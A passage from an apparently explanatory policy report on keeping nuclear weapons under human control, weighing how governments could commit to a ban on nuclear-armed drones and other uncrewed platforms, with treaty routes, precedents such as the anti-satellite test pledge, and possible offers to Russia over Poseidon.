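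| American, British and French working paper | Summer 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Not clearly |
| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use | Not clearly |
| US-Chinese statement | 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
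| US defence authorisation act | December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle that people act to carry out the President's nuclear decisions | No |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23 | 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably not, if an operator supervises the control link |

### Twenty hours in the air

Suppose an American drone takes off with a nuclear bomb during a crisis. A general has ordered the flight, but the President has not decided whether to attack. Twenty hours later the drone is still circling when its radio link fails.

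The United States has not broken the promise it made with China, because that promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and nobody has decided to use them. If the link to the uncrewed platform comes back and the President orders an attack, an officer at a ground station can send the release command, which puts a human in the loop as the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review requires.

The review requires a person to take part in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision. Depp and Scharre ask whether that phrase extends to steps further down the chain of command, before and after the President decides. Even if it covers moving a bomb within reach of its target, the general who ordered the flight took part in that action, which is enough to meet the requirement.

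The review also promises a human in the loop for decisions to "terminate" nuclear use. This gives the critic a better argument, since nobody can call off an attack by a drone that has lost its link. But ballistic missiles can't be recalled after launch either, and the Pentagon plainly did not mean to give those up.

The British promise applies "at all times", so it covers the twenty hours. However, it commits Britain to political control, which ministers can exercise with nobody near the weapon. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. British governments evidently accept that political control can work through orders written in advance, and a drone could carry such orders in its software.

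*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold each other to it. More precise definitions would help with systems like Perimeter, but they would not cover a nuclear-armed drone unless they also addressed where the weapon is and who is with it. The commitment therefore needs a separate sentence about platforms.

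### Who opposed resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*). The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

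They objected mainly to the resolution's balance, timing and scope, not to keeping launch decisions in human hands. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, the three governments objected that the text didn't sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeated their 2022 promise almost word for word, which shows that it survived the change of American president in January 2025. According to RSIS, a Singapore research institute, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to debate the matter before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

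Pakistan's first complaint could help a drafter, because nuclear-armed drones are one of the risks outside command systems. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states also urged nuclear powers to publish national policies affirming human control. A government that publishes one could add a sentence about uncrewed platforms. The Assembly put the resolution's subject on its agenda for the session that began in September 2026.

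### Talks in late 2026

Governments often talked about human control in the last months of 2026 but wrote little down. In their separate accounts of the September meeting between Trump and Xi at the White House, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures because they have no enforcement or verification.

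On 11 November, Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's report that China, Russia and the United States were discussing a deal to control AI in the nuclear field. Their leaders met in Shenzhen eight days later and issued a declaration, but none of the four points in the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), mentions AI or human control. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin afterwards acknowledged the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would have to comply with it.

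Trump and Xi reached an oral understanding in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither side put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the two governments must still decide which operations it covers and how much human participation is enough. The understanding covers more kinds of decision than the 2024 sentence but is even less precise, and the general who ordered the drone flight would satisfy it.

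Most of the pressure for a firmer commitment comes from states without nuclear weapons. In early December, 75 countries at a conference reviewing the nuclear ban treaty called for full human control of nuclear weapons, ETV Bharat reported. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference.

### Five routes to a commitment

A drafter has to trade speed against durability, although the slower routes last less reliably than their reputation suggests.

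| Route | Who must agree | How soon | How a state could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy | One government | Weeks or months | A new leader revokes it |
| Parallel declarations | Each government, for itself | Days or months | Any government withdraws its own |
| Joint statement by the five permanent Security Council members | All five | Perhaps a year, if relations allow | A member ignores it |
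| Bilateral treaty | Two governments and, for the United States, two-thirds of senators voting | About two years at best | A party gives notice, typically three or six months |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Effectively every participating state | Many years, if ever | A state stays out, or leaves after giving notice |

Depp and Scharre recommend starting with a national policy. The US Secretary of Defense could issue one without asking Congress or any foreign government, and engineers would then know what not to build. But the next secretary could cancel it just as easily. American policy on landmines, for example, changed under three presidents, in 2014, 2020 and 2022.

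A law would make the policy more durable. Congress could withhold money for certifying any aircraft to release nuclear weapons with nobody aboard, and a president would then need a new law to go ahead. Such a law would probably last about as long as Congress supported it. In 1993 Congress banned research that could lead to new low-yield nuclear weapons, then repealed the ban ten years later at the Bush administration's request.

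Parallel declarations can be very fast. In 1991 Gorbachev took eight days to answer Bush's promise to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons. Each government chooses its own words, which avoids months of bargaining over a shared text but lets each leave out whatever it finds awkward. Russia, for example, might promise never to put nuclear weapons on drone aircraft but not mention drones at sea.

The five permanent members of the Security Council, all recognised nuclear powers under the NPT, could make the commitment in a joint statement. They issued one on 3 January 2022, affirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and soon raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. The statement had no procedure for complaints, so the other members could only protest. A joint statement by the five would also leave out India, Pakistan, Israel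 and North Korea.

A bilateral treaty could include inspections, which the quicker routes are unlikely to provide. New START entered into force in February 2011, less than two years after talks opened in 2009, but its negotiators could borrow from an earlier treaty. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, only a few votes more than it needed. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a return to treaties of this kind as unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes.

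Governments also leave or suspend treaties when they feel threatened. The United States left the INF Treaty after six months' notice, and Russia suspended New START although the text had no provision for suspension. Russia's war against Ukraine made landmines look useful again to countries that had renounced them. Bjertén and Varella describe how Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty banning landmines, while Ukraine declared its obligations suspended.

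The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the least suitable route. They take place mainly in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons, so they are poorly suited to nuclear weapons. They also concern weapons that find and attack targets without human intervention, which might exclude a nuclear drone with an operator at a ground station. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so Russia alone can block a result. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that the General Assembly added informal consultations in New York in 2024, but those can't produce a treaty by themselves.

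Large majorities at the UN haven't changed this. In November 2025 a committee of the General Assembly voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution asking the Geneva talks to finish the elements of an agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States meanwhile told the same committee that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

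A rule on nuclear platforms doesn't need to mention AI, and leaving the term out would avoid that American objection. Diplomats could still raise the rule in talks about AI, where they may find more willingness to cooperate. Perry World House suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might have better prospects than other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. The new US-Chinese dialogue would be a natural place to raise the rule.

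### The anti-satellite pledge

The United States has recently tried combining a national policy with parallel declarations. On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the country would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite" missile tests. A direct-ascent missile flies from Earth and hits a satellite without first going into orbit. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites this way, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

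Other governments soon made the same pledge. Canada did so in May, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and France were among those that joined before the end of the year. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to do likewise, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. The remaining EU members joined as a group in 2023, bringing the total to nearly forty.

Hardly any of those states had such a weapon. Only the United States, China, India and Russia have destroyed satellites with direct-ascent missiles, and of these only the United States made the pledge. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The pledge also covers only tests, so a state can keep the missiles and use them in a war. It doesn't cover lasers or weapons that attack from orbit.

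No state carried out another such test in the three years after Harris's announcement, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked. States had carried out four in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. If the pledge had no effect and tests continued at random at that rate, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance of three years without one.

A nuclear-drone pledge could, like the anti-satellite pledge, be a single sentence that other governments can repeat. Compliance would be harder to check, because a state could load a bomb onto a drone inside a hangar, while a destroyed satellite leaves debris that several countries can track by radar. The anti-satellite pledge was also a response to a test that had just endangered astronauts, including Russian ones. No nuclear-armed drone has yet caused an accident that would give diplomats a similar opportunity.

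### Scharre and Lamberth's conditions for success

Scharre and Lamberth studied past attempts at arms control and concluded that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they find it, and military value matters most. A limit works best if it is clear, states can keep to it and see whether others are complying, and few countries have to agree.

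A ban on nuclear-armed drones is clear if its public version is short. "No nuclear weapons on drones that can come back" is about as simple as the ban on poison gas, which Scharre and Lamberth cite as an effective clear line. The model clause is much more complicated because it also covers one-way vehicles that wait for orders. Diplomats could put the short sentence in a public declaration and the exceptions in an annex.

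Nuclear-armed uncrewed platforms have little military value for the United States, which has hidden submarines, but they could be valuable to a state that doubts it could retaliate. A ban may fail the most important condition for such a state.

States could easily keep to the ban in peacetime, since nearly all of their nuclear platforms already have crews, but war might make this harder. Scharre and Lamberth describe how early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombing broke down once commanders found them impractical in combat. A government that had lost most of its aircrew but still had optionally crewed bombers would be similarly tempted to break the ban.

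It helps that few states would need to agree. Only nine have nuclear weapons, and an agreement among the United States, Russia and China would cover most of the world's warheads and many of the largest drones. Verification is the weakest point. Scharre and Lamberth accept that states can sometimes rely on their own intelligence instead of formal inspections, but that works poorly for a weapon stationed under the sea.

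They also stress reciprocity, because in wartime the fear that an enemy will respond in kind restrains armies more than international disapproval does. This is a problem for the United States, which can't credibly threaten to build nuclear drones in response to Russian ones if its own generals don't want them. It would have to offer or withhold something else.

### What each nuclear power wants

The United States has the least to lose from a ban, so long as it can keep the B-21's uncrewed mode for conventional missions. Trump wants an arms control agreement, and a ban on nuclear-armed drones would be much easier to announce than cuts in warheads. His administration would probably refuse a UN text. Members of Congress might also object if the commitment were binding on the United States but not on Russia.

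Russia has the most to lose because of Poseidon. It also dislikes discussing this subject in UN forums. When a General Assembly committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, Russia voted against it and complained that the resolution undermined the expert talks in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In November 2026 Russia won a committee vote on its own AI resolution by 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, but the text explicitly excludes military uses, CNews reported. Russia has also wanted any multilateral nuclear talks to include Britain and France.

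China's position is more promising than its reputation suggests. Its objection to negotiating reductions, that its arsenal is smaller than those of the United States and Russia, doesn't apply to a rule about crews, which sets no limit on numbers. That objection still stands in the way of broader talks, and shortly before the Shenzhen summit the Kremlin's spokesman said that China opposed putting nuclear disarmament on the agenda. China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A state with that policy has little reason to send nuclear-armed drones on patrol before it is attacked, and Beijing could present a ban as following from its existing doctrine.

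China has also shown that it will take useful steps voluntarily. ECFR notes that China rejected calls for new agreements on announcing missile launches, but warned the United States before testing missiles in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A parallel declaration would fit this pattern better than a treaty. But China is building very large undersea drones and may not want to discuss what they are for.

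Britain and France could join while giving up almost nothing. All of Britain's own nuclear weapons are on crewed submarines, and France's are on crewed submarines and aircraft. Both governments avoid talks that might limit their small arsenals, and France announced an increase in March 2026, but a ban on nuclear-armed drones wouldn't limit the number of warheads. Their early support would also partly meet Russia's demand to include them.

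India and Pakistan would watch each other, and India would also watch China. Pakistan might want to keep the option of nuclear-armed drones because Indian conventional strikes can reach its aircraft and missiles, as the fighting of May 2025 showed. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise to keep them off uncrewed platforms, but it could endorse a statement addressed to all states. North Korea voted against resolution 80/23 and advertises its underwater drone, so the other nuclear-armed states should not make their promises depend on its agreement.

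### Offers to Russia

One offer would exempt Russia's existing Poseidons, as some agreements do for weapons that exist when they take effect. Nobody outside Russia knows how many there are, so Moscow could declare thirty before building them. The exemption would also let Russia leave Poseidons waiting at sea, which is the use the rule most needs to prevent. It would permit nothing else new, because the model clause already allows Russia to fire a Poseidon straight at a target from a crewed submarine.

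Banning only the waiting patrols is a better offer. Russia could keep its weapons, its submarines and its plans for retaliation. Nothing it has officially announced requires Poseidon to wait alone, so Putin could present the promise as existing navy practice. In return, the United States could promise never to fly the B-21 on nuclear missions without a crew. Neither country would give up anything it has in service, which makes agreement easier but limits what it achieves. The bargain's main defect is that Washington could do little to check whether Russia had left a weapon on the seabed.

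A cap on carrier submarines would be much easier to check. Russia has one in service, one on trials and one under construction, so a cap of three would stop the programme roughly where it is. But these submarines have crews, and a cap would limit only the size of the force, not what a Poseidon does after launch. It could accompany a ban on waiting patrols. Russia would want something in exchange, perhaps a limit on American submarines or missiles.

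Negotiators could instead count each Poseidon as one warhead in a future treaty. Under the old New START limit of 1,550 warheads, twelve Poseidons would use less than 1 per cent of Russia's allowance. Russia could accept that without much sacrifice, and the treaty would for the first time oblige it to declare how many Poseidons it had.

Limits on missile defence would address the reason Russia gives for building Poseidon. When Putin announced the weapon in 2018, he linked it to America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty that had restricted missile defences. But in January 2025 Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences, later called Golden Dome, and that May he put its cost at $175 billion. He is very unlikely to limit it in exchange for a dozen torpedoes, and the Senate might reject the deal if he agreed to one.

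The trade might not work even if Washington agreed. Shipyards, designers and naval officers now have an interest in keeping Poseidon, and Russia could retain it in case a later US president resumed work on missile defence. A smaller exchange is more realistic. The United States could give advance notice of some missile defence tests, and Russia could do the same for Poseidon tests. This wouldn't remove Russia's motive for having the weapon, but it would only require extending the launch notifications the two countries already exchange.

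### Promising not to build what nobody has

A fair objection is that a pledge by states with no nuclear-armed drones would not require them to change anything. Britain would promise to continue its current practice, Russia would keep Poseidon, and North Korea would ignore the pledge. The same happened with the anti-satellite pledge, which dozens of states without such missiles joined and three important states did not. A pledge that requires no change might do harm if governments took credit for it and stopped trying to limit the weapons that already exist.

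The usual reply is that such promises are easiest to make before anyone has built the weapon. Once an air force has squadrons of nuclear drones, it also has officers whose careers depend on them and a manufacturer with employees in many legislators' districts. A policy adopted earlier can stop the first funding request. Depp and Scharre make a version of this argument, saying that an official American policy would guide weapons developers and might prevent programmes elsewhere.

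The ban on blinding lasers provides some evidence for the reply. In October 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States cancelled a laser rifle programme that same month. China had been offering a portable blinding laser for sale and reportedly stopped making it about five years later. At least two countries therefore gave up a real product. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the clearest successes.

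The comparison has limits, because armies had many other ways to disable a soldier and lost little by giving up that one. A government that fears a disarming first strike may see fewer alternatives to a nuclear drone. The pledge is therefore most likely to influence undecided states, such as a country that has adequate submarines but whose air force wants to experiment with nuclear drones. It would do much less to restrain a government that already believes it needs the weapon to survive.
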